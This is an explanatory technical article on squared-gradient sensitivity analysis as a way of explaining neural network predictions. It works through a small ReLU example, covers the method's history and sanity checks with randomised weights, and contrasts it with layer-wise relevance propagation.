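# Squared gradients as explanations of neural network predictions: what sensitivity analysis measures and why its heatmaps are scattered

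## How a squared-gradient heatmap is computed

Sensitivity analysis explains a single prediction of a neural network. It scores each input, such as a pixel of a photograph, by squaring the rate at which the network's output changes when that input changes slightly. A heatmap shows each pixel's score by colour or brightness. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) lists medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and predicting mutagenicity (whether a chemical causes genetic mutations) among the method's applications, and image classification as a more recent one. The method needs little computation and only a few lines of code. Researchers disagree about how well it explains predictions, because the scores measure the slope of the output rather than its value, and the heatmaps often look noisy.

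### The network and its gradient

A network that classifies images is a function that turns a list of pixel values into a list of class scores. The input x = (x₁, …, x_d) contains the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, so d = 150,528 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The output contains one score for each class, such as "cat" or "car", and the prediction is the class with the highest score. We write f(x) for the score of the class we want to explain.

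A neural network has layers of neurons between its input and output. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In many image networks, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums as they are and sets negative sums to zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and sensitivity analysis later leaves them unchanged.

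A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = 4[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1)] + ReLU(x₂ + 3x₃)

It has three hidden neurons, one for each ReLU, and the output is the sum of their values, weighted by 4, −4 and 1. At the input x = (2, 1, 0), these values are 2, 1 and 1, so f(x) = 8 − 4 + 1 = 5. The expression in square brackets rises from 0 to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x₁, so it is flat at x₁ = 2.

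The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which f changes when only x_i changes. Raising x₃ from 0 to 0.1 raises the score from 5 to 5.3, which is a rate of 3. Raising x₂ by 0.1 raises it from 5 to 5.1, a rate of 1, and raising x₁ has no effect. The derivative is the limit of this rate as the step shrinks to zero, so it describes the function only very close to the given input. The gradient, written ∇f, is the list of all the partial derivatives, here (0, 1, 3).

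Nudging one input at a time would take more than 150,000 runs of the network for the photograph. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies the gradients for training, delivers all the partial derivatives in a single backward pass. It applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting from the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, spell out the rules for the usual layers of an image network:

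- At a weighted sum, the signal travels back along each connection and picks up that connection's weight as a factor. In a convolutional layer, which applies one small filter at every position of the image, this amounts to a convolution with the flipped filter.
- At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the neuron's sum was positive in the forward pass, and becomes zero otherwise.
- At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, the whole signal goes to the neuron that held that value.

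Where several paths arrive at the same neuron, their signals add up.

In the three-input network, the backward pass starts with a 1 at the output, and the hidden neurons receive 4, −4 and 1. Their sums in the forward pass were all positive, so every ReLU passes its signal back unchanged. The input x₁ connects to two hidden neurons, each with a weight of 1, and receives 4 − 4 = 0. The input x₂ receives 1 × 1 = 1, and x₃ receives 1 × 3 = 3, which agrees with the results of nudging the inputs. A ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, where its graph has a corner. Simonyan and colleagues' rule sets the signal to zero there.

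### From the gradient to the picture

The common definition of the score, as Montavon and colleagues state it, is

R_i(x) = (∂f/∂x_i)²

with the derivative taken at the input x under study. For the three-input network the squared-gradient scores are therefore 0, 1 and 9. Their sum, 10, is the squared length of the gradient.

To compute a heatmap for a photograph, the analyst first runs an ordinary forward pass, which gives the class scores and records which ReLUs were active and where each pooling maximum lay. The analyst then picks a class. Simonyan and colleagues picked the class with the highest score, while Montavon and colleagues, working with handwritten digits, picked the true class. Each class score is a separate function of the pixels with its own gradient, so the analyst can also compute heatmaps for lower-scoring classes, each with one more backward pass. The backward pass gives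 three derivatives of the chosen score at every pixel, one per colour channel. The sum of their squares is the pixel's value in the heatmap.

Plotting software usually scales the colours so that the highest score gets the strongest colour. The heatmap then shows how the pixels compare with each other, but not whether the gradient as a whole was large or tiny. On a grey scale, the three-input example would show x₃ in white, x₂ at a ninth of full brightness and x₁ in black. Simonyan and colleagues' network classified an image by averaging its predictions over ten cropped and mirrored versions, so they also computed a map for each version and averaged the ten maps.

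Squared derivatives can be summed over any group of inputs that belong together. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Each word enters the network as a vector of 300 numbers, and its score is the sum of the 300 squared derivatives. The heatmap is the text with its words coloured by score.

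Pixels share a common scale, but the inputs of other networks may not. Recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres, for example, multiplies its values by ten, which divides the derivative by ten and the squared score by a hundred. Scores for inputs in different units can be compared only after rescaling, such as by each input's range in the data.

### Variants of the score

Many studies that use the gradient do not square it. When each pixel has one value, as in a greyscale image, the obvious alternative is the absolute value |∂f/∂x_i|. This ranks the pixels in the same order, because squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers. Squaring does increase the contrast. Derivatives of 1 and 3 become 1 and 9, so a squared map gives more of its brightness to the few pixels where the derivative is largest in magnitude.

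In a colour image the order can change as well, and what matters is how one combines the three channels. Take a pixel A with the derivatives (3, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, and a pixel B with (2, 2, 2):

| Rule for combining the channels | Pixel A | Pixel B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (Arras and colleagues) | 9 | 12 | B |
| Square root of the sum of squares (Samek and colleagues) | 3 | 3.46 | B |
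| Largest absolute value (Simonyan and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | A |

The sum of squares and its square root always rank pixels in the same order. The largest absolute value uses only the steepest channel, so it can rank a pixel such as A above a pixel such as B. Samek and colleagues computed their heatmaps both with the square root and with the largest absolute value.

Arras and colleagues tested the scores by deleting words in order of score. They point out that the choice between the gradient's norm and its square doesn't affect this test, which uses only the order. The choice did matter when they used the scores as weights. For each document, they multiplied every word vector by the word's score, added up the results and plotted the documents as points in a plane. The unsquared norm produced dense clusters that partly overlapped, while the squared norm gave a visibly better picture.

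All these variants discard the sign of the derivative, so a pixel gets the same colour whether brightening it would raise the score for "car" or lower it by the same amount.

### Class score or class probability

Most classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities with a final step, the softmax. If z_k is the score of class k, the probability of class c is p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). One can differentiate either z_c or p_c, and the two heatmaps may differ. Taking the logarithm of p_c gives z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k), and differentiating both sides leads to

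∇p_c = p_c(∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the bracket equals the sum, over all classes k other than c, of p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k). The gradient of the probability therefore depends on how ∇z_c differs from each other class's ∇z_k, with each difference weighted by that class's probability. When the network is confident in class c, the other classes' probabilities add up to nearly zero, so the gradient is also close to zero.

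Suppose the three-input network computes the score of one class, and a second class always has a score of 0. At x = (2, 1, 0) the scores are 5 and 0, and the first class has a probability of 0.993. The gradient of that probability is 0.00665 × (0, 1, 3). The squared gradients are still in the proportion 0 to 1 to 9, but the two nonzero ones are about 22,600 times smaller than those of the class score.

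The order of the inputs can also change if the second class's score depends on the input. Suppose that score is 3x₃. It is still 0 at this input, so the probability remains 0.993. But raising x₃ now raises both class scores equally, so the difference between their gradients is (0, 1, 0), and the heatmap value of x₃ drops from the highest to zero. The heatmaps of the class score and the probability can therefore rank different inputs first and both be correct, because the class score reflects the evidence for one class alone, while the probability depends on how the classes compare.

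Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score, the value just before the softmax. They gave their reason when describing a related technique, which searches for an artificial image that maximises the score of a class. The probability of a class can rise because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images less distinct. Montavon and colleagues also take f to be the value just before the softmax.

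In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explain a decision with the gradient of the class probability rather than the score, and they keep its signs. They note that this explanation becomes a vector of zeros wherever the probability is flat, but they regard the definition as a good fit for Gaussian process classifiers, whose probabilities are seldom completely flat. The problem is more serious for a deep network that assigns a probability of 0.9999 to its top class, which is a good practical reason for using the score.

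With two classes and a single output score, differentiating the probability instead of the score hardly changes the heatmap. The probability is the sigmoid of the score, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so by the chain rule its gradient is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))∇z, which is the score's gradient multiplied by the same factor at every pixel. The two maps therefore look the same after the plotting software rescales the colours, unless the score is so high that the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and every derivative to 0. This comparison is an exercise in Birchfield's (2026) lecture notes, *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

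### Origins and present use

In the 1990s several groups computed the sensitivity of a network's output to its inputs to build better networks, not to explain individual predictions. In *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Zurada (1994) modelled the production of gallium arsenide chips and wanted to drop measurements that carried no information. A paper appended to that report, by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete, defines sensitivity as the partial derivative of an output with respect to an input, and combines its values over the training set by mean square, average absolute value or maximum. Inputs with low combined sensitivity are candidates for removal. The paper also rescales the derivatives when inputs and outputs have different ranges.

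One of its tests used a network with four inputs and two outputs, in which the fourth input was irrelevant to both outputs. The sensitivities to that input were low for both outputs, and a network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When the researchers instead removed an input that the procedure had not recommended removing, the error stayed near 0.25 per example, against a target of 0.001. The procedure already used the squared derivative, but averaged it over a whole data set to rank the inputs.

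In 1995, Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek linked a network's performance on new data to how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input, and proposed criteria for choosing between networks on that basis (*Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*). Dimopoulos and Lek later helped bring the derivative to ecology as a way to interpret networks. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods for determining how much each environmental variable contributes to a network's output, the first of which uses partial derivatives (*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*). Arras and colleagues cite both papers as sources for sensitivity analysis.

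The term "saliency map", now a common name for gradient heatmaps, has a separate history. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 brain scans from eight people to predict how fast each person was moving their eyes, then mapped the importance of every point in the brain volume. The largest cluster of high values lay in the visual cortex. They defined an input's saliency as how much the network's training error increases when that input is removed. This measure depends on the whole training set and the correct answers, while a squared-gradient score can be computed from the network and a single example.

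Baehrens and colleagues used derivatives to explain individual decisions. They observed that earlier work on neural networks had considered only the whole set of examples. They illustrated the difference with points in a plane, where one class forms a triangle. The two coordinates are equally important over the whole data set, but the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate near two of the triangle's edges, and on both along the third edge and at the corners. For classifiers that have no gradient, they fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier's decisions and differentiated that.

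In one such case, a classifier separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, one with smaller petals than *versicolor* and one with larger petals, so the explanations for the two species pointed in opposite directions. Squared derivatives would have marked petal size as important for both species without showing that the directions differed.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks, citing the work of Baehrens and colleagues as a precedent. Their network had been trained on 1.2 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A single backward pass through it produced a map for any image, without further training or annotation.

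The gradient map is still taught in computer vision. In Birchfield's notes for a University of Washington course, written largely with an AI model, students train a small network to tell cats from cars and then build a saliency map from the gradient of its score. This is the first visualisation method in the chapter on understanding image networks.

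## The case for sensitivity as an explanation

Baehrens and colleagues, who first offered gradients as explanations of individual decisions, wanted to know how a prediction would change if the input changed. They had drug discovery in mind, where chemists regularly decide how to modify a promising compound. A chemist who learns that a compound is probably mutagenic also wants to know which substructures raise that probability. The gradient of the class probability shows this through the sign and size of each entry, and it points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Because the gradient describes the classifier's behavior, it is a valid explanation even when the classifier has a high error rate.

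Baehrens and colleagues tested the idea on 6,512 compounds with known laboratory results. They described each compound by how often it contained each of 142 substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. They did not give the classifier a list of substructures known to be toxic. When they ranked all 142 by average gradient, nine of ten known toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth ranked 81st and occurred in very few compounds. Five substructures known to counteract toxicity had a mean rank of 138.

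Individual gradients also showed an exception to the general pattern. Epoxides, a group of toxic substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the compounds that contained them, except in steroids, where the gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the toxic effect of epoxides.

This is good evidence for gradients but only partial evidence for squared gradients, because squaring would have placed the toxic and protective substructures together at the top of the ranking. The classifier was also a smooth function of 142 meaningful counts, a much easier case than a deep network with 150,000 pixel values.

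For photographs, Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where they took the magnitude of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x its first-order Taylor expansion is:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) δ_i

The derivatives now serve as the weights. Simonyan and colleagues also offered a second interpretation, in which a large derivative marks a pixel where a small change affects the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object.

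They used this expectation in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They took sample colours for the object from the top 5% of pixels in the gradient map and for the background from the bottom 30%, and a standard segmentation algorithm then drew the outline. The correct box was missing from their five guesses for 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. Their entry the year before was also trained on locations and had an error of 50.0%. The gradient map evidently contains information about where the object is, although the colour segmentation also contributed to the result, and an object's location need not coincide with the pixels the network relied on.

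### Two exact meanings of the squared score

Neither argument explains why one should square the derivative. Two short calculations do.

Suppose every input receives a small random error ε_i with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the errors on the other inputs. By the Taylor expansion, the score changes by about Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) ε_i. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, and a constant factor enters the variance squared, so

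Var f(x + ε) ≈ σ² Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² = σ² Σ_i R_i

Input i therefore causes a fraction R_i / Σ_j R_j of the output variance. In the three-input network, with scores of 0, 1 and 9, errors with σ = 0.1 produce an output variance of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The error on x₃ causes 90% of it, the error on x₂ 10%, and the error on x₁ none.

The approximation works well here because the network is exactly linear around x = (2, 1, 0), and normally distributed errors of this size reach the nearest corner in fewer than one draw in a thousand. It fails at σ = 1, where the formula gives a variance of 10 but the true value is about 5.5. x₁ causes about 14% of the true variance despite its score of zero, because in about one draw in six it falls below 1, where the function is no longer flat.

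Calculating the output variance from squared gradients alone also requires the input errors to be independent. A change in lighting, for example, violates this assumption because it affects neighbouring pixels together. If x₂ and x₃ always received the same error, the variance would be (1 + 3)²σ² = 16σ² instead of 10σ². The correct formula then includes products of different derivatives, whose signs are lost when the gradients are squared.

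The second calculation makes Simonyan and colleagues' remark about small changes precise. Consider all changes δ to the input that have a fixed small length r, where r² is the sum of the squared changes to the individual inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score can change by at most about r‖∇f‖, and it does so only if δ is proportional to the gradient:

δ_i = ± r (∂f/∂x_i) / ‖∇f‖, and hence δ_i² / r² = R_i / Σ_j R_j

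The normalised score is thus input i's share of the squared length of the most effective small change. In the example with r = 0.1, this change raises x₂ by 0.032 and x₃ by 0.095, which raises the score from 5 to 5.316. Changing x₃ alone by 0.1 would raise it only to 5.3. Each input also accounts for the same share of the resulting change in the score. For x₃, this is 3 × 0.095 = 0.285 of the 0.316, or 90%.

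This result depends on how one measures the size of a change. If each input could instead change by up to r regardless of the others, the most effective change would move every input with a nonzero derivative by the full r, however large or small its squared score.

Both calculations are about changes near the given input, and a defender of sensitivity analysis need not claim that it explains anything more. Binder (2022), in *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps*, lists sensitivity to the inputs as one of several definitions of an explanation, each suited to a different question, and believes that no single method is best for all of them. He is one of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, a rival method that divides the score itself among the inputs. On this view, someone who wants relevances that add up to f(x) is asking a different question.

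### Averaging over many inputs

The squared derivative has a further use in engineering, where analysts average it over all the inputs a model may receive. For a random input X, the average is

ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i (X))²]

Ilya Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko connected such averages, called derivative-based global sensitivity measures, to an established measure of importance in 2009. That measure, the total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that involves input i, either alone or in combination with other inputs:

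S_i = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except X_i)] / Var f(X)

Estimating S_i directly can take a very large number of model runs. The derivatives provide an upper bound:

S_i ≤ C_i ν_i / Var f(X)

The bound requires independent inputs, an output with finite variance and a derivative with a finite mean square. The distribution of X_i must also satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which means that, for some constant C_i, Var g(X_i) ≤ C_i E[g′(X_i)²] for every smooth enough function g of that input. For a normal distribution, the best C_i is the variance. For a uniform distribution on an interval of length L, it is L²/π². *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a more general version, in which a weight function multiplies the squared derivative. The proof of the bound holds the other inputs fixed, applies the Poincaré inequality to f as a function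 of x_i alone, and then averages over the other inputs.

Suppose each input of the three-input network varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 4. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 4 in the first quarter of x₁'s range and 0 in the rest, so its mean square is 4.

| Input | Average squared derivative | Upper bound on the index | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
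| x₂ | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| x₃ | 9 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The bound for x₃ is useless because it is above 1, and no input can account for more than all of the variance. The bounds also rank x₁ above x₂, although the true index of x₁ is slightly lower, because the output changes steeply with x₁ over a short range and doesn't depend on it beyond that range. A bound can show that an input matters little, if it is small enough, but not that the input matters much.

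Analysts therefore use the bound mainly to screen out unimportant inputs with little computation. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, stress that the tighter the inequality, the better the screening, and give an example with normal inputs where the bound and the index both equal one half. *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) warns that the bound can be too high, especially for interactions between inputs. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2023) uses the bound because estimating the indices directly could require too many evaluations.

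This theory supports Zurada's practice of discarding inputs whose mean-square sensitivity is low, at least where the inputs are independent. It gives much less support to a single heatmap, because the score at one point can differ greatly from the average. At x = (2, 1, 0), for example, x₁ has a score of zero, but its average score over the whole range is 4. Pixels in photographs also depend strongly on their neighbours, which violates the bound's assumption that inputs are independent.

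### Practical merits

A squared-gradient heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass, and the analyst chooses only a class and a rule for combining the colour channels. Other methods require more decisions. Integrated gradients average the derivative along a path to the input, so they need a reference input where the path starts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an input that represents the absence of a feature, typically set to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for every layer. One experiment in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used four rules in a single network, one of them with a parameter that fell from 1.0 to 0.01 across the layers.

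The gradient with respect to the inputs also depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks with different weights but the same output for every input have the same squared-gradient map. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) recounts that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made this property, called implementation invariance, one of their axioms for integrated gradients in 2017. The gradients in the 2026 paper's title are taken with respect to the weights, and these can differ between two such networks.

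Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, lacks this property. It also sets negative signals to zero as they pass back through a ReLU. In the three-input network, the signals of 4 and −4 therefore no longer cancel, because guided backpropagation drops the −4 and gives x₁ a value of 4. We can replace ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 1) with 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), which is equal for every x₁. At x₁ = 2 both of the new neurons are inactive, so guided backpropagation now gives x₁ a value of 0, even though the function and its gradient are unchanged.

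### Tests with randomised networks

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers, leaving the rest intact. Second, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing about the true relation between images and classes.

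The tests used Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs that was randomised in 17 steps, and several small networks for images of digits and clothing. The maps were compared by the rank correlation of their signed values, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the similarity of their edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. The rank correlation of absolute values is the same for squared gradients as for the gradients themselves, because squaring preserves the order of absolute values.

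Plain gradients passed both tests, as their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signs of their values soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it depends on the model.

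In later work with other networks and data, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues similarly found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing this test as a necessary condition for even the most naive explanation method. The test is easy for plain gradients to pass, because the backward pass multiplies by the network's weights and it would be surprising if random weights left the map unchanged.

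Binder and colleagues showed that a method can also pass for a bad reason. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the similarity is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so their low similarity may partly reflect that. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of random weights from the amount of noise in a map.

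They also object that a faithful map should change only partly. Randomisation from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and an input that doesn't affect their output stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a good explanation should have stayed similar too. They still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

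The outcome can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing several objects and trained separate networks to recognise different ones, to test whether a map followed the object its network was trained to recognise. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, and they saw no reason to prefer either method based on such tests.

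Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and took them up again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The second measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing two maps. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as complexity after randomisation minus complexity before, divided by complexity before. A squared-gradient map that is already scattered for the trained network may have little room to become more complex, so it could score badly on this version even though it depends on every weight.

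Researchers still use the original test, with reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic. After the last three layers of an image network were randomised, the similarity values for plain saliency maps were between 0.19 and 0.42, while one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation stayed at about 0.99 or higher on two of the measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and relies on rank correlation and edge directions. The problem with noise remains, since two unrelated noisy maps also have a rank correlation near zero. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), the original test and both revisions gave values at or near zero for Grad-CAM, a coarser gradient-based method, at every level of network accuracy, and the study judged all three unsuitable for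 evaluating it.

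## The case for explaining the score instead of its slope

A heatmap that changes when the weights change does depend on the network, but it may still not explain what its reader wants to know. The researchers who developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have objected to sensitivity analysis on these grounds since 2015. They want an explanation to account for the score itself, and squared gradients describe only how the score would change if the input changed.

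### Two questions about a car

Montavon and colleagues object that sensitivity analysis of a car detector shows which changes to an image would raise or lower its score for "car", but not the more basic matter of what in the image produced that score. A chemist who wants to modify a compound needs the first kind of answer, but an engineer checking that a car detector responds to the car and not to the road needs the second. Samek and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2015 and concluded that partial derivatives do not, strictly speaking, explain a classifier's decision. The objection has since become standard. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) gives it as the limitation of sensitivity analysis, but recommends the same gradients for changing how a network classifies an input.

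Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue mathematically in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. A score can be high where the function is flat or low where it is steep. They also want to explain a prediction relative to a neutral state, f(x) = 0, where a two-class classifier is undecided, and the gradient doesn't necessarily point to such a state.

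In the three-input network, for example, moving the input from (2, 1, 0) against the gradient lowers the score from 5 to 4 by the time the input reaches (2, 0.9, −0.3). Further steps in that direction leave the score at 4 because x₁ stays at 2. Reducing the score to zero also requires lowering x₁ to 0, which the gradient at the starting point does not indicate.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster. Yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Changing the flower pixels to show the hidden parts would probably raise the score, so they expect sensitivity analysis to highlight the flowers. But the flowers are not evidence of a rooster, and the prediction rests on the bird's red comb and wattle.

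This example is an illustration and doesn't measure what happens when those pixels change. The reasoning also has a gap, because turning flowers into feathers is a large change to many pixels, while a derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel. The score could be much higher after the large change but flat at the start, and the flowers would then have low squared gradients.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, make a similar argument with a computed heatmap for a photograph of a scooter, where the empty street has high sensitivity. They explain that adding motorbike-like structures to the street would certainly raise the score. The high sensitivity was observed, though in only one image, but the explanation for it has the same gap as the rooster example.

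The two questions are easy to confuse. In his 2026 lecture notes, Birchfield correctly describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would affect the prediction most. He then calls it a pixel the network is "looking at", which suggests that the prediction is based on what the pixel shows.

An experiment in the same chapter shows why this reading can mislead. A network learned to tell cats from cars using training photographs in which every car image had a small white square in the top-left corner. On test photographs without the square, the largest gradient still fell in that corner 56% of the time. The empty corner may have mattered to the prediction, because for this network a missing square is evidence against "car".

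### What the scores add up to

The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The score f(x) appears nowhere in this equation. A few changes to the three-input network show how loosely the two are connected:

| Function and input | f(x) | Gradient | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
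| Original network at (2, 1, 0) | 5 | (0, 1, 3) | 10 |
| Same input, 7 added to f | 12 | (0, 1, 3) | 10 |
| Same input, f doubled | 10 | (0, 2, 6) | 40 |
| Original network at (0.5, 1, 0) | 3 | (4, 1, 3) | 26 |

Adding a constant changes no derivative, so the sum of squared derivatives stays at 10. Doubling f doubles every derivative, which quadruples the sum. The sum can even rise as f falls, as in the last row. Arras and colleagues note that the sum is not directly related to the amount of evidence for a class.

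Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, calculate how much of the score the squared gradients do account for. They take a very small step against the gradient, from x to ξ = x − δ∇f(x), and write the score at x as the score at ξ plus the difference. Where the function is locally linear, this gives

f(x) = f(ξ) + δ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)²

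With δ = 0.01, the three-input network has f(ξ) = 4.9, and the second term is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The squared gradients distribute this 0.1 of the score among the inputs and leave 4.9 unexplained. Montavon and colleagues conclude that only the relative sizes of the inputs' scores are meaningful.

A defender of sensitivity analysis can accept all of this and reply that the level of f often has no meaning by itself. In a softmax classifier, adding 7 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a method that ignores the added constant loses nothing. Doubling f also leaves the heatmap unchanged once the plotting software rescales the colours. Samek and colleagues partly concede the point about the level of f. LRP was originally designed for classifiers in which a score of zero means maximal uncertainty, but they expect maximal uncertainty to occur at some positive score in a network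 trained on many classes.

### When slope and contribution disagree

The critics' objection matters most when someone reads the scores as contributions to the prediction. One simple way to check a contribution is to set one input of the three-input network to zero and see how far the score falls from 5:

| Input | Value | Squared-gradient score | Fall in f when the input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
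| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The two columns rank the inputs in opposite orders. x₁ accounts for most of the score but gets a zero because the output has saturated and no longer rises with x₁ at x₁ = 2. A defender of sensitivity analysis would say that zero correctly describes how the output changes with x₁, since x₁ can take any value above 1 without affecting the output. Measuring the effect of removing x₁ requires either removing it or adding up the slope from 0 to 2, as integrated gradients do.

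The input x₃, by contrast, has a value of zero and adds nothing to the sum inside its neuron, yet it has the highest score. Samek and colleagues argue that if an input measures how strongly a feature is present, it should count as relevant only if the feature is there and the classifier reacts to it, whereas the gradient captures only the reaction.

Montavon and colleagues saw something like this in 2015 in a small network with 400 hidden neurons that had learned to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The squared-gradient maps put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected, but also a considerable amount on the border of the image, which contained no information.

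However, a high score on an empty area can be correct, because absence can be evidence. Samek and colleagues themselves point out that the missing strokes on the left of a 3 help to distinguish it from an 8. An input value of zero also doesn't always mean that something is absent. In the digit-detection network, black pixels had the value −0.5, and in networks that subtract the average colour from each image, zero stands for average brightness.

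Squaring also removes the gradient's sign. In an example from Arras and colleagues, a post from a newsgroup about space, LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative relevance for every class shown except motorcycles. For those same classes, sensitivity analysis highlighted "ride" weakly, in the same colour as supporting words. The methods do not always disagree so clearly. For a post about medicine, Samek and colleagues found that both picked out words such as "sickness", "body" and "discomfort".

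Keeping the derivative's sign instead of squaring it, as Baehrens and colleagues did, shows whether raising an input would raise or lower the score, but not whether the input's current value supports the class. For example, if an input of −2 enters a sum with a weight of 3, its derivative is +3 but it contributes −6. A word represented by 300 numbers also has 300 signed derivatives, and combining them into a single sign requires a further rule.

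A linear model shows the difference between slope and contribution. For f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i, the squared-gradient score of input i is w_i². This does not depend on x, so every image gets the same heatmap, even a completely black one. Samek and colleagues (2016) contrast these scores with the terms w_i x_i, which vary from image to image and add up to f(x).

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their sensitivity map is also constant within each piece. The three-input network has squared gradients of 0, 1 and 9 for every input with x₁ > 1 and x₂ + 3x₃ > 0, whether f is 4.1 or 400. A constant map accurately describes a linear model, which responds to small changes in the same way everywhere, but it can't explain why two images received different scores.

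The last difficulty is that the scores depend on the inputs' units. Measuring x₃ in units ten times smaller cuts its score from 9 to 0.09, well below that of x₂, although the network makes the same predictions.

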